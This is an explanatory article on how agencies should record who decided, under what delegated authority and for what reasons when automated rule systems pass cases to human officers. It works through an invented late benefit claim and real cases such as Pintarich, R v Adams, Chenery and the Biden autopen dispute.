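# Recording human judgment and authority when automated rules reach their limits

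## What happens when a rule hands a decision to a person

Benefits agencies, hospitals and banks use rule systems, which are software that applies fixed or learned rules to cases and produces a decision, a recommendation, a warning or a block. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, covers everything from programs that calculate payments using a formula in legislation to machine-learning tools that make predictions. Cases that do not fit the rules go to a person, who makes a discretionary decision, a choice that the rules leave to that person's judgment within legal or organisational limits.

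A decision record is the stored account of one decision. It includes what the system produced, who decided, under what authority, on what evidence and why. Most of its readers were not there when the decision was made. They may be appealing against it, supervising the person who made it, or auditing the agency a year later.

### A late claim

In an invented example, a benefits agency's system refuses any claim that arrives more than 28 days late, but the law lets an officer accept a late claim for "good cause". A claim worth 3,200 is due on 2 March 2026, and the claimant files it online on 11 April, 40 days late. The system compares the two dates with the limit and refuses the claim within seconds, without anyone at the agency looking at it.

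The refusal notice gives the claimant a chance to explain the delay. The claimant replies that they were in hospital and attaches a discharge letter. No rule in the system covers hospital stays, so the system puts the claim in a queue for officers.

On 16 April the claim reaches officer 4417 (a staff number), who holds a delegation. This means that the holder of a power has granted it to someone else, usually with limits on scope, amount and time. The head of the agency has the power to accept late claims and has delegated it to officer 4417 for claims under 5,000. The officer can therefore accept a late claim for 3,200, but would have to refer one for 6,000 to someone more senior, however good the explanation.

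The discharge letter shows that the claimant was in hospital from 27 February to 7 April and had two operations. The agency's call log shows that the claimant rang the helpline on 8 April. But the claimant had a phone on the ward and could probably have filed in the last week of the stay. Officer 4417 thinks few patients would have done so, and accepts the claim. This is an override, a person's decision to depart from what the rule system decided, recommended or blocked. The agency now has a refusal, an explanation, a referral and an acceptance on file, each with the time it was made. Together they form an audit trail, the time-ordered set of records from which someone can reconstruct a decision or action.

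The invented agency in our example applies a real test. The Government of Canada's *Digest of Benefit Entitlement Principles Chapter 3*, which covers late claims for employment insurance, equates good cause with doing what a reasonable person would do to find out about their rights and responsibilities. The claimant has to prove good cause, and loses if doubt remains. A claimant who had some justification but not enough does not have good cause. Good cause must also last for the whole delay, and if it covers only part, it helps only if that part runs up to the day of filing. So if our claimant had gone home on 7 April and let three weeks pass without asking anyone anything, the hospital stay would not have helped.

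### Why the rule could not settle it

The scheme's 28-day limit is easy to program, but the words "good cause" are not. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on formally verified law, gives deadline calculations as an example of what formal rules can capture. "Good cause" is what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open-textured. *Metis AI* (2026) repeats Hart's distinction between a "core of settled meaning" and the "penumbra of doubt" around it. A claimant in a coma clearly has good cause and so falls in the core, while one recovering from surgery with a phone on the bedside table falls in the penumbra.

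Legislators often use vague words like "reasonable" and "fair" deliberately, to give courts discretion case by case, as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) generally favors turning law into code, but accepts that some of this vagueness should stay. The Canadian guidance shows why a benefits agency might agree. The section on reasons for delay in the Government of Canada's *Digest of Benefit Entitlement Principles* says that no time limit can be set beyond which good cause is impossible, because individual circumstances always count. Without assigning weights, the guidance has officers consider the length of the delay, whether the claimant's statement is credible, whom the claimant asked and how, and what the claimant did to sort the problem out.

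That absence of weights is a central part of discretion. Ombudsman Western Australia's *Good decision making and practices* describes discretion as a choice to act or not, to approve or not, or to approve with conditions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says the facts alone do not determine a discretionary decision, since the decision-maker also chooses how much weight to give each one. Two honest officers could therefore read the same discharge letter and reach different decisions.

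Sometimes the difficulty is just that the system lacks a fact. *Martin Paterson v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026) is a British benefits appeal about a man who phoned a helpline in October 2023 to claim universal credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, and was wrongly told to wait three months. He claimed online seven weeks later with help from a Jobcentre, and the Department for Work and Pensions paid him from the date of the online claim. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back because the lower tribunal had not established what information he gave on the call, or whether the department took phone claims of that type.

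Several rules could also have applied in Paterson's case. An online claim normally counts from the day the office receives it, but if officials helped the claimant make it, it counts from the day the claimant first mentioned needing help. A phone claim counts from the day the claimant completes it. Each rule is clear enough, but someone has to work out which one fits what happened. Rules also sometimes contradict each other. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that turning legislation, policy and procedure into program rules can expose anomalies in all of them, and wants agencies to resolve these while they build the system. That seems right for contradictions noticed in time, but officers have to deal with the rest.

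Legislators can also write exceptions into the rule, which can limit who may ask for one but does not necessarily remove the need for judgment. The British grounds for extending the time limit for claiming universal credit, which the Upper Tribunal sets out in *KA v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, include a disability, an illness with medical evidence, and a failure of the department's computer system. A programmer could turn each of these into a tick-box, but the claimant must also show that, because of the circumstance, they "could not reasonably have been expected" to claim earlier, and someone has to judge what was reasonable. In the Upper Tribunal's *CU -v- Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2026), a man with severe back pain had lost before a tribunal that ignored his background, including the fact that he did not know he might be entitled. The Upper Tribunal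 held that this was too narrow and that his circumstances counted as a whole, but it then weighed them itself and still decided against him.

### Four ways of combining rules and people

In the late claim example, the system decides and a person may override it. Agencies can divide the work differently, and a good way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

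If officer 4417 never opens the file, the refusal stands. It also stands for every claimant who reads the refusal notice and gives up. Those cases contain no human judgment to record, so the override records cover only the people who wrote back. This makes them limited evidence of whether the 28-day rule is fair.

The system can instead recommend an outcome and leave the decision to a person. The software marks the claim "40 days late, refuse", but the claim remains undecided until an officer decides it. The danger is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. An officer who clicks "agree" two hundred times a day is formally the decision-maker but may exercise little judgment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that the system display an explicit message to officers that the final decision is a matter for their judgment, which is easy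 to do and probably helps a little.

A system can also block a case until a person unlocks it. Here the software would freeze the late claim, neither refusing nor accepting it, until an officer released it. If the officer does nothing, the claimant waits. The officer also has a reason to release the claim regardless of its merits, which is to get the queue moving, so the record needs to show why the block was wrong for this claim.

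Finally, a system can decide alone within limits that a person set. One signed example is the *Arrangement under section 7C of the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989* (2018), from Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration. In it, an official, Natasha Cole, acting as delegate of the departmental Secretary, arranges for a named computer program to make twelve listed kinds of decision for the Secretary. One is to cancel a medicine's registration when the person it is registered to asks in writing. No officer needs to act in each case. Because Cole made the human choice once, in advance, a reader can trace a cancellation to a person only if its record leads back to the arrangement.

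Cancelling an entry at its owner's written request calls for little judgment, which is presumably why it is on the list. "Good cause" would be a much riskier addition. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who hold that only prescriptive rules translate readily into code and that a provision requiring judgment needs a human decision-maker. But according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the courts have not clearly said whether a person must exercise every discretion, and agencies should get independent legal advice before automating one. The independent member Kate Chaney introduced a bill in the Australian parliament on 7 September 2026 that would go further. According to the summary in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the parliament-tracking site OPAX, it would generally prevent the automation of discretionary judgments,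 with exceptions.

### What goes into the record

Eight fields are enough for the late claim.

| Field | Entry for the late claim |
|---|---|
| System output and version | Refusal: 40 days late, limit 28. Late-claims rule, version 3.2, 11 April 2026, 09:14 |
| Evidence seen | Claimant's statement; hospital discharge letter; helpline call log for 8 April |
| Person | Officer 4417 |
| Authority | Delegation from the head of the agency to accept late claims under 5,000; this claim is for 3,200 |
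| Decision | Override of the refusal; late claim accepted |
| Reasons | Claimant was in hospital from before the due date until day 36 and rang the helpline the next day. Filing from the ward was possible, but a reasonable patient after two operations might well not have done it. Good cause for the whole delay |
| Time | 16 April 2026, 14:32 |
| Effect | Claim goes to assessment as if on time. Does not settle whether the claimant qualifies for the benefit |

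Ombudsman Western Australia has a similar list for public records in general: what someone did, where and when, why, who took part and under what authority. Automation makes it necessary to add the system's output and version. If the agency raises its limit to 42 days in June, anyone who reruns the claim after that will get an acceptance, and the officer's override will look pointless unless the record includes the old version number.

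Person and authority are separate fields because a staff number does not prove that someone had the power to make the decision. The same distinction appears in government checklists for audit trails. Many decision-makers also have a legal duty to give reasons.

Different readers use the same field to answer different questions. The claimant in our case won and has nothing to appeal, so in the second column we suppose that officer 4417 had refused.

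| Field | Appellant | Supervisor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| System output and version | Did the system count the days correctly? | Did the officer depart from the system? | Does version 3.2 give this output for these dates? |
| Evidence seen | Did the officer have my letter? | Should the officer have asked for more? | Are these documents on file, with dates before the decision? |
| Person | Did a human being look at this? | Whose work is it? | Who was using this staff number that day? |
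| Authority | Could this officer refuse me? | Should this have come to me? | Was the delegation in force, and was the amount inside it? |
| Decision | Did I lose on lateness or on something else? | How often does this officer override? | Does the decision match the status in the payment system? |
| Reasons | Why was my explanation not good enough? | Would the rest of the team have agreed? | Do the reasons address the legal test? |
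| Time | How long do I have to appeal? | How long did the claim wait? | Did the officer write the reasons then, or later? |
| Effect | What have I lost, and from what date? | What does the agency have to do next? | Did the agency do that and nothing more? |

An auditor may want to know who approved the 28-day rule or who tested version 3.2. The record of one decision will not show this, because those events happened long before the claim arrived. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue for keeping records across the whole process, human and technical, starting before the decision and continuing after it. They call this reviewability and model it on the review of human decisions in administrative law.

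*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) has the most detailed proposal for recording a single decision, listing ten questions that the record should answer. Most of them match the fields above. The others include why the matter was not already settled, what the decision does not establish, and where and on what grounds someone can challenge it. The question of what the decision does not establish is the reason for the last sentence of the effect field. "Accepted" means only that the agency has forgiven the delay, but a colleague in the payments team could easily read it as "entitled". The eight fields have no place for a route of appeal, so the agency would have to put that in the letter to the claimant or add a ninth field. Brandes also says that an ordinary event log is enough when nothing was unsettled, so a claim that arrives ten days late and passes the rule does not need a decision record.

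Requiring a field does not guarantee that people will use it properly. Brandes examined 25 of the statements that online platforms file under EU law when they restrict content. In one, the required field for the facts contained the word "VIDE", French for "empty".

Something similar happened in a real late claim, described in the Upper Tribunal's *KA* judgment. A mother who managed her disabled son's affairs asked the British government to backdate his universal credit by a month. An official phoned her on 18 January 2023 and noted her explanation that the tax credits she received for him had ended and that it took time to get an appointment for advice. The official refused the same day. Measured against the eight fields, the passage quoted in the judgment records the evidence, decision and time fairly well and cites the right regulation, but it identifies the officer only as "The Decision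 Maker". In a single sentence of reasoning, the officer found that the "reasons stated by Name" did not fall within the prescribed circumstances, but did not explain why. The word "Name" appears there because somebody had forgotten to fill in the template.

The judge at the first appeal called this reasoning "thin", but the refusal stood. In July 2026 the Upper Tribunal dismissed the mother's further appeal, holding that only her own circumstances counted, not her son's, and that nothing she had described was on the list. An internal review had given her the first of these reasons, but she did not get a full explanation until the first appeal was decided in February 2025, two years after the phone call.

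## Showing who decided and under what authority

Even if the record in the *KA* case had named the official, the mother would not have known whether that person was allowed to decide. A reader has to trace the official's authority back to the law that created that authority to find out.

### From the statute to the official

An Act of Parliament gives a statutory power to a particular office, such as a minister, a commissioner or the head of an agency. The holder of that office rarely has time to use the power in every case, so other people have to act.

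Delegation is one way to show who had authority to decide, since each step should leave a document. Australian tax law, for example, lets the Commissioner of Taxation cancel interest on late tax. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia explained that the Commissioner had delegated that power to the office of Deputy Commissioner, and that officers further down were authorised to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. Anyone who doubts an officer's power can ask to see the authorisation, then the delegation, then the Act.

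British ministries often work without such documents. Under the Carltona principle, an official in a minister's department can generally use the minister's powers in the minister's name. The principle comes from a wartime case, *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which an assistant secretary at a ministry had decided to requisition a factory. The company argued that one of the commissioners named in the regulations should have decided personally. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because ministers have too many functions to attend to them all. This is "not strictly a matter of delegation", according to a later judgment quoted in the Administrative Law Matters blog post *Escape from Carltona* (2020), because the official's decision is legally the minister's own.

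An auditor who asks a ministry for the delegation may therefore find that there is none, even though the official had authority to decide. The auditor has to check instead whether the official worked for that minister and whether Parliament intended the minister to decide in person. Sometimes the Act makes that intention explicit. Three provisions of the Immigration Act 1971 ruled out a decision by someone acting under the minister's authority, and the courts took this to mean that officials could use the minister's other powers under the Act. Elsewhere judges have to infer what Parliament intended, partly from the workload. In 1990 the Home Secretary's department had 274 mandatory life sentences to consider, and the courts accepted that junior ministers could decide how long those prisoners had to serve before they could be released.

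### R v Adams

In 1973 the British government could detain suspected terrorists in Northern Ireland without trial. Detention began with an interim custody order, which lasted up to 28 days, or longer if the police referred the case to a commissioner. On 21 July 1973 the government made such an order against Gerry Adams, later a prominent politician in the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. A Minister of State, who ranked below the Secretary of State, signed it. Adams tried to escape that Christmas Eve and again the following July. Courts convicted him both times of attempting to escape from lawful custody and sentenced him to a total of four and a half years in prison.

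Adams did not appeal at the time. But the government releases many of its papers after 30 years, including a legal opinion of 4 July 1974 by J. B. E. Hutton QC, the legal adviser to the Attorney General. Hutton had been asked for directions on prosecuting Adams and three others for the first escape attempt. He thought a court would probably hold that an order was valid only if the Secretary of State had considered the case personally. The prosecution went ahead anyway. Adams learned of the opinion in October 2009 and obtained permission to appeal more than 40 years late. He lost in Northern Ireland in 2018 but won in the UK Supreme Court in *R v Adams* (2020).

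There was no evidence that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had considered the case, and both sides argued the appeal on the assumption that he had not. Lord Kerr, writing for all five judges, held that the Minister of State could not decide for Whitelaw under the Carltona principle, mainly because of the wording of the detention law. One paragraph let the Secretary of State make an order if it appeared to him that someone was suspected of involvement in terrorism. The next let ministers of any of three ranks sign "an interim custody order of the Secretary of State". Lord Kerr thought the drafters must have deliberately separated making an order from signing it. A junior minister who did both would not be signing the Secretary of State's order.

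Two further points supported this reading. The power was a serious one because it could lead to indefinite detention without trial. Requiring personal decisions would not have overwhelmed the Secretary of State either, because Merlyn Rees, who took over the job in March 1974, personally considered every order. The order against Adams was therefore invalid and his custody unlawful. Escaping is an offence only if the custody is lawful, so the court quashed both convictions. These included the conviction for the second escape attempt, although a commissioner had separately ordered Adams's detention by then, according to the UK Supreme Court's case summary.

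David Howell, now Lord Howell, was one of the Ministers of State in Northern Ireland in July 1973, and does not know whether the signature on the order was his own. In *The Supreme Court's misunderstanding in the Gerry Adams case*, Howell (2020) argues that the court got both the law and the facts wrong. On the law, he says that government and Parliament both understood the power to sign as a power to decide. The police had to be able to detain someone on the basis of the signature, without asking for proof that the Secretary of State had looked at the file.

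He says Whitelaw was often away in London or at his constituency home in Penrith, and that ministers usually consulted him by telephone or message. He is "absolutely sure" they would have consulted him about someone as important as Adams. They may not have written it down, because they believed the junior minister's signature was enough.

Howell makes a good practical point about the police, since on the court's reading nobody who saw the order could tell whether it was valid. His reading of the law accounts less well for the words "of the Secretary of State", and he does not mention that Rees managed to consider every case. He describes what ministers usually did by telephone, but does not claim to remember this call. The court never tested whether the call took place, because the prosecution did not argue that it had. If someone had written "Secretary of State consulted by telephone, agrees"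 on the file in 1973, the prosecution might have had an answer.

Administrative Law Matters treats the outcome as ordinary law, since courts had long accepted that a statute's wording can displace the Carltona principle, and this wording did. The blog is more critical of Lord Kerr's suggestion that there may be no presumption in favour of the principle, but that remark was not needed to decide the case. So the principle survives, and for most ministerial decisions an official's name and department are still enough. It is hard to know in advance which powers are the exceptions, though the ministers of 1973 thought they knew.

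### The letter that was not a decision

In *Adams*, someone had clearly made a decision, and the question was whether the right person had made it. In *Pintarich*, the officer had the authority to decide, but he had not made a decision, even though a letter that looked like one had gone out.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, discussed the debt with Pintarich by telephone, and they agreed on a lump-sum payment. Pintarich said he asked for the agreement in writing so he could show his bank.

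The letter carried the Deputy Commissioner's printed name but no signature. In it, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it called a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on the last day. In February, Celantano told the accountant that the request to cancel the interest was still under review. In May, the office refused most of the request and asked for another A$344,604.90.

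Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system generated the text and sent it. He did not read the letter first and could not explain how the sentence about interest got into it.

The Federal Court of Australia held, by two to one, that the office could still collect the interest. The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with Pintarich about the natural meaning of the letter. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Here there was only the outward act. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could pay the tax late, but had not yet reached any conclusion on the interest, partly because he thought he lacked the power. Under an internal policy, officers at his level should not cancel more than A$75,000, though his formal authorisation had no limit.

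The evidence of what Celantano had in mind came largely from the file. By the time of the trial he could not independently remember the telephone call, but he had written in his note of it that Pintarich had to pay the tax in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Four months after the letter, he also wrote a memorandum recommending that a more senior officer refuse most of the request, which would have made little sense if he had already granted it. The internal records therefore outweighed the letter, which was the only one of these documents Pintarich had seen.

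Justice Kerr dissented. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it unread with a typing error in it, the office would have been bound by it, and he thought a template was no different. He accepted that some official-looking papers have no effect, such as a tax demand from a dog catcher. But Celantano was the right officer, dealing with the right request, and nothing in the letter would have warned Pintarich that it was a mistake. He thought an agency should not be able to disown a decision because of what its officer was privately thinking. He also thought it out of date to require a mental process when computers already made many government decisions with no human thought about the individual case.

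The majority replied that such mix-ups were unlikely to happen often, but Justice Kerr doubted this. In October 2018, the High Court declined to hear a further appeal because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success (The Tax Institute, 2018). The title of a later journal article on the case, *‘It is a bad look’*, comes from a senior tax officer.

Justice Kerr seems to have the stronger practical argument, since people who deal with an agency have to rely on what it sends them. But the majority's rule is still the law, and Australian agencies have to plan for it. At a minimum, an agency should show the officer the final text of a letter before sending it, and store the officer's conclusion with the letter so that a reader can see whether they match.

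When a computer makes the whole decision, there is no officer's conclusion to record, so legislators have to make someone responsible for it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), written for Australian agencies that want new legislation drafted, says that automated decisions need express authority in an Act. The Act must also nominate a person, by position or title, as ultimately responsible, usually by treating the computer's decision as that person's own. The therapeutic goods arrangement in the previous section is an example. This approach makes clear who is ultimately responsible, but that person is usually a minister or department head who has probably never heard of the case. A record that names only this person would mislead a reader who wants to know whether anyone looked at the case.

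### The autopen dispute

An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature in ink. American presidents have used autopens for decades. In 2025, the machines became the subject of a political fight over who had made some of President Joe Biden's decisions.

In a 2005 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that a president who has decided to sign a bill may have a subordinate affix the signature, for example by autopen, but may not delegate the decision. A pardon does not even need a presidential signature if someone can show that the president made the decision, a federal appeals court said in 2024, according to Racket News' *Timeline*.

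In October 2025 the Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee published a staff report based on interviews with 14 former Biden aides. The committee's summary, *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025), says that aides hid Biden's decline and took some executive actions without his direct authorisation. The committee's chairman, James Comer, called the actions that staff had performed and signed by autopen "null and void".

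Biden's staff kept a binder of decision memos, on which the president was to sign or initial his approval or disapproval. The Post Millennial's *Even Biden’s White House staffers did not know who operated the autopen* reports that the committee found gaps in the custody of the binder. The committee also found many cases in which nobody had recorded the president's approval of an action, or the chief of staff's approval to use the autopen.

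The most disputed example is a set of pardons signed on 19 January 2025, Biden's last full day in office, some of them for members of his family. The New York Sun's *Oversight Committee Calls on DOJ To Investigate Legitimacy of Biden Pardons* quotes the committee as saying that the pardons apparently came out of an in-person meeting, of which no record from the time exists. The committee says that the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, approved the pardons verbally, and that one of his advisers then emailed staff to confirm that Zients had approved them for autopen signature.

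The Republican-led House Oversight Committee argued that autopen actions should count as invalid unless documents prove the president's approval. Biden says he made all the decisions himself. House Oversight Democrats (2025) replied that the 14 witnesses consistently contradicted the Republican claims and described a fully engaged president. The committee cited no direct evidence that anyone else made the decisions, according to CBS 58's *GOP-led Oversight Committee says Biden pardons signed by autopen are ‘void’*, and it did not subpoena Biden. Fortune (2025) found no concrete example in the committee's report of a policy that took effect without his knowledge.

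That standard is stricter than the appeals court's, which requires evidence of the decision but, as Racket News describes it, not a written record. A memo could be missing because aides acted alone or because the president said yes in a meeting where nobody took notes. Testimony from people in the room can help establish which happened, although former aides have an obvious interest in saying that the president decided. The committee's claim that the records were poor is better supported. The binder was supposed to document both the president's decision and the permission to use the machine, but for the January pardons, the email documents only the permission.

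The dispute remains unsettled. President Donald Trump announced in November 2025 that he had terminated Biden's autopen-signed executive actions, a step the House Oversight Committee welcomed (*Chairman Comer Applauds President Trump’s Termination of Biden Executive Actions*, 2025). Federal prosecutors also opened a criminal inquiry, but a source told CBS News that they had dropped it because they could not find a "legal hook" (*Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*). However, the Justice Department indicated on 5 March 2026 that it was still investigating (FOX 2 Detroit, *DOJ signals it’s still digging into Biden autopen use*, 2026).

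A printed name on a computer record, like an autopen signature, shows that someone with access to the system produced the document, but not who that person was or who told them to produce it.

### What governments ask of audit trails

In its guide to automated decisions, the Commonwealth Ombudsman asks Australian agencies whether their audit trails have clearly identifiable links to authorised delegations "at every stage of the process". The trail should start from the authority in the legislation, show who is authorised to decide, and record who made the final decision and when. The Ombudsman also wants agencies to be able to run a report comparing people's decisions with the delegations they held, and to match each user's system permissions to their delegation. These last two measures are the most useful because they can reveal or prevent a mistake before anyone appeals.

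Canadian departments have to answer similar questions in a form, the wording of which is in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). They state whether the audit trail provides information to trace "the chain of legislative authority" for the decision (12.1), identifies precisely which version of the system supported each decision (12.7), shows who the authorised decision-maker is (12.8), and records changes to the system (12.11). They also state whether they log overrides (12.3.1). Departments answer yes or no, once when they design the system and again before they start using it.

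Neither document makes such an audit trail compulsory. The Ombudsman states that the checklist items are not mandatory. In Canada the assessment is mandatory, but the answers mostly count toward a score, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and questions about precautions, including the audit trail, up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the precaution points gets 15% off its risk score.

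Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it in the "high impact" band. If the department earns at least 62 of the 77 precaution points, the risk score falls by 15% to 76.5 points, or 45% of the maximum. The system then drops to "moderate impact", where the government may require fewer safeguards. The department could therefore answer "no" to the question about the authorised decision-maker and still get the full reduction by earning enough points elsewhere. An extra "yes" lowers the risk score only if it raises the precaution total to the 62-point threshold.

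Departments must publish their final results, and the secretariat tells them to be ready to provide supporting documents on request. Even so, a published "yes" is a department's own description of its system. Neither government's document reports testing whether real audit trails contain these links. The documents are therefore good evidence of what officials think a record should show, but very weak evidence that actual records meet that standard.

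### Checking officer 4417's authority

To check an officer's authority, the auditor establishes when the officer made the decision and finds the delegation in force at that moment, which may not be the one in force today. The auditor then compares the decision with the delegation's scope, amount and dates. Finally, the auditor traces the delegation back to the section of the Act that created the power, checking at each link that the person who signed held the power and that the law allowed them to delegate it to someone in the recipient's position.

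Suppose that officer 4417's delegation had expired at the end of 15 April, the day before the officer accepted the late claim, and nobody had noticed.

| Step | Where the auditor looks | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the decision | System log | 16 April 2026, 14:32 |
| Delegation in force at that time | Register of delegations, as it stood on 16 April | None. The last one ended on 15 April |
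| Scope | Text of the expired delegation | Accepting late claims, so it would have covered this decision |
| Amount | The same text, and the claim | Limit 5,000, claim 3,200, so it would have covered this too |
| Links to the statute | Signature of the head of the agency; the sections that create the power and allow delegation | All sound, but they lead only to the expired delegation |

The officer had no delegated power to accept the claim. It makes no difference that the reasons were good, that the same decision would have been valid a day earlier, or that the officer sincerely believed the delegation was still running. Celantano, by contrast, thought he had less authority than he did. His mistake did not reduce his actual power, and mattered only as evidence that he had not yet made a decision.

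The record in the previous section would not have revealed the problem, because its authority field has no dates and would look the same on 15 and 16 April. The field needs the delegation's reference number and its start and end dates. It should also link to a stored copy of the delegation, because an agency that overwrites its register with each renewal cannot show later who held which delegation on a given day.

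The check is worth finishing even after one step fails, because the other answers show how to repair the decision. Here only the date is wrong, so a colleague with a current delegation, or the head of the agency, can read the file and decide the claim again. If the claim had been for 6,000, renewing the officer's delegation would not have been enough.

Whether the agency may replace the first decision depends on the country and the statute. In Australia, as Justice Kerr noted in *Pintarich*, a decision-maker can in some circumstances treat an invalid decision as no decision and decide again. The new decision should carry its own date and refer to the old one, and nobody should edit the old entry to make it look valid. An invalid decision often continues to have practical effects until someone sets it aside, so the claimant may have received money in the meantime.

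The agency's lawyers might also rely on the Carltona principle. If a British minister held the power and officer 4417 worked in that minister's department, the officer might not have needed a delegation. The argument is harder here because the power belongs to the head of an agency. However, Administrative Law Matters lists cases in which courts have applied the principle to police forces and tax authorities.

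The agency could have prevented this by tying system permissions to delegations, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends. The officer's option to accept late claims would then have disappeared from the screen at midnight. Even without that link, a daily report checking decisions against delegations would have shown the problem on 17 April. The auditor should still run that report now, because if the head of the agency signed one delegation for the whole team, every late claim the team has accepted since midnight on 15 April has the same defect.

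## Recording the reasons for a decision

A reader needs the recorded reasons to know why officer 4417 accepted the late claim and whether the officer had thought about it at all. A valid delegation would show only that the officer was allowed to accept it.

Having to write reasons is supposed to make officials more careful. An officer who must explain why a hospital stay excuses a 40-day delay will probably notice that the claimant was at home for the last four days, and will have to account for those days. Reasons also help the losing party decide whether to appeal and what to argue, and they give a court something to check. In *Vavilov* (2019), the leading Canadian case on how judges review officials' decisions, the Supreme Court of Canada called reasons "the primary mechanism" by which officials show that a decision is reasonable. Judges now quote that passage in visa cases such as the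 Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024).

### Where the law requires reasons

Even so, many legal systems have no duty to give reasons for every decision.

| Jurisdiction | General duty? | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No | Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that denies a written application must briefly state its grounds, unless the denial is self-explanatory or affirms an earlier one. Formal hearings require fuller findings |
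| United Kingdom | No | Many statutes require reasons. Courts add a duty where fairness demands it. In *Doody* (1993), the Home Secretary had to explain any departure from the minimum term that judges recommended for a life prisoner |
| Canada | No | Under *Baker* (1999), fairness requires written reasons for some decisions, for example when a lot is at stake for the person. An officer's notes can count as reasons |
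| Australia | No | In *Osmond* (1986), the High Court found no general duty in the common law. Under a 1977 statute, people affected by many federal decisions can request a written statement of findings, evidence and reasons |
| European Union | Yes, for the EU's own institutions | The duty is in the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. National authorities largely follow national law |

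Under the Australian arrangement, the agency has up to 28 days after the request to write the statement, so an official may be explaining a decision made weeks earlier. Without a note made at the time, nobody can tell how much of the statement the official remembered and how much they reconstructed. A decision record should therefore contain reasons that the official wrote when making the decision, even where the law lets the agency wait until someone asks for them.

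### Reasons that arrive too late

Agencies that gave weak reasons for a decision often offer better ones in court. American courts refuse to consider the new reasons, a rule that goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission found no fraud and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price. But it decided that they should get back only what they had paid plus 4% interest, while the other preferred shareholders received stock in the new company. The Commission said it was only applying principles that courts had already established for trustees and others in positions of trust.

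The Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The Commission also argued in court that its long experience of reorganisations justified a stricter approach. That might have been a good reason, but the Court would not uphold the order on that ground because the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order. Congress had given this judgment to the Commission, and judges who accepted a ground that the Commission had never adopted would be making the judgment themselves. By contrast, *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out, courts regularly uphold laws for reasons that Congress never gave, and uphold lower courts' rulings even when those courts gave the wrong reasons.

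The managers gained little from winning, because the Commission reconsidered the problem, gave new reasons and reached the same result, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1947.

An agency that records no reasons for a decision may still have to explain it in court. *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a highway through a Memphis park, which the Secretary of Transportation had approved without formal findings. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the law did not require formal findings, but it rejected the affidavits the government had prepared for the lawsuit as "post hoc" rationalizations. It sent the case back for a review of the full administrative record. If the record was not enough, the lower court could require the officials who made the decision to testify about their reasons.

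The most recent of these cases was about DACA, a program that let people who had come to the United States as children stay and work there temporarily. In September 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, ended it and gave only one reason, that it was unlawful. A court found the explanation inadequate and gave the department a chance to improve it. In June 2018 Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memorandum giving three reasons, two of them new.

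In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider the two new reasons. Nielsen could have made a new decision for new reasons by following the required procedures, but she chose to explain Duke's decision, which limited her to Duke's reasons. A dissent argued that the rule restricts only what lawyers may argue, and that Nielsen headed the department. The majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker".

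The government, supported by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, called it an idle formality to demand a new decision first. The second *Chenery* case makes that objection understandable. The majority answered that people can respond to an agency properly only if they know its reasons in time, and that litigants should not have to contest reasons that keep changing. This seems right for a program that hundreds of thousands of people had built their lives around. For a benefit claim of 3,200, the better argument is that writing a few sentences on the day takes much less work than deciding the claim twice.

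In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), the English Court of Appeal accepted that an authority may use later evidence to clarify the reasons it gave for a decision, but generally not to replace them.

### Treating a guideline as a rule

Sometimes the reasons show that the official never made the choice the law required. Suppose our benefits agency has guidance to refuse late claims from patients who had a phone in hospital, and officer 4417 writes, "Claimant had a phone. Guidance says refuse." The legal test is only whether the claimant had good cause for claiming late, so the officer was wrong to treat the guidance as binding. Lawyers call this error fettering, and it can happen with any guideline or policy.

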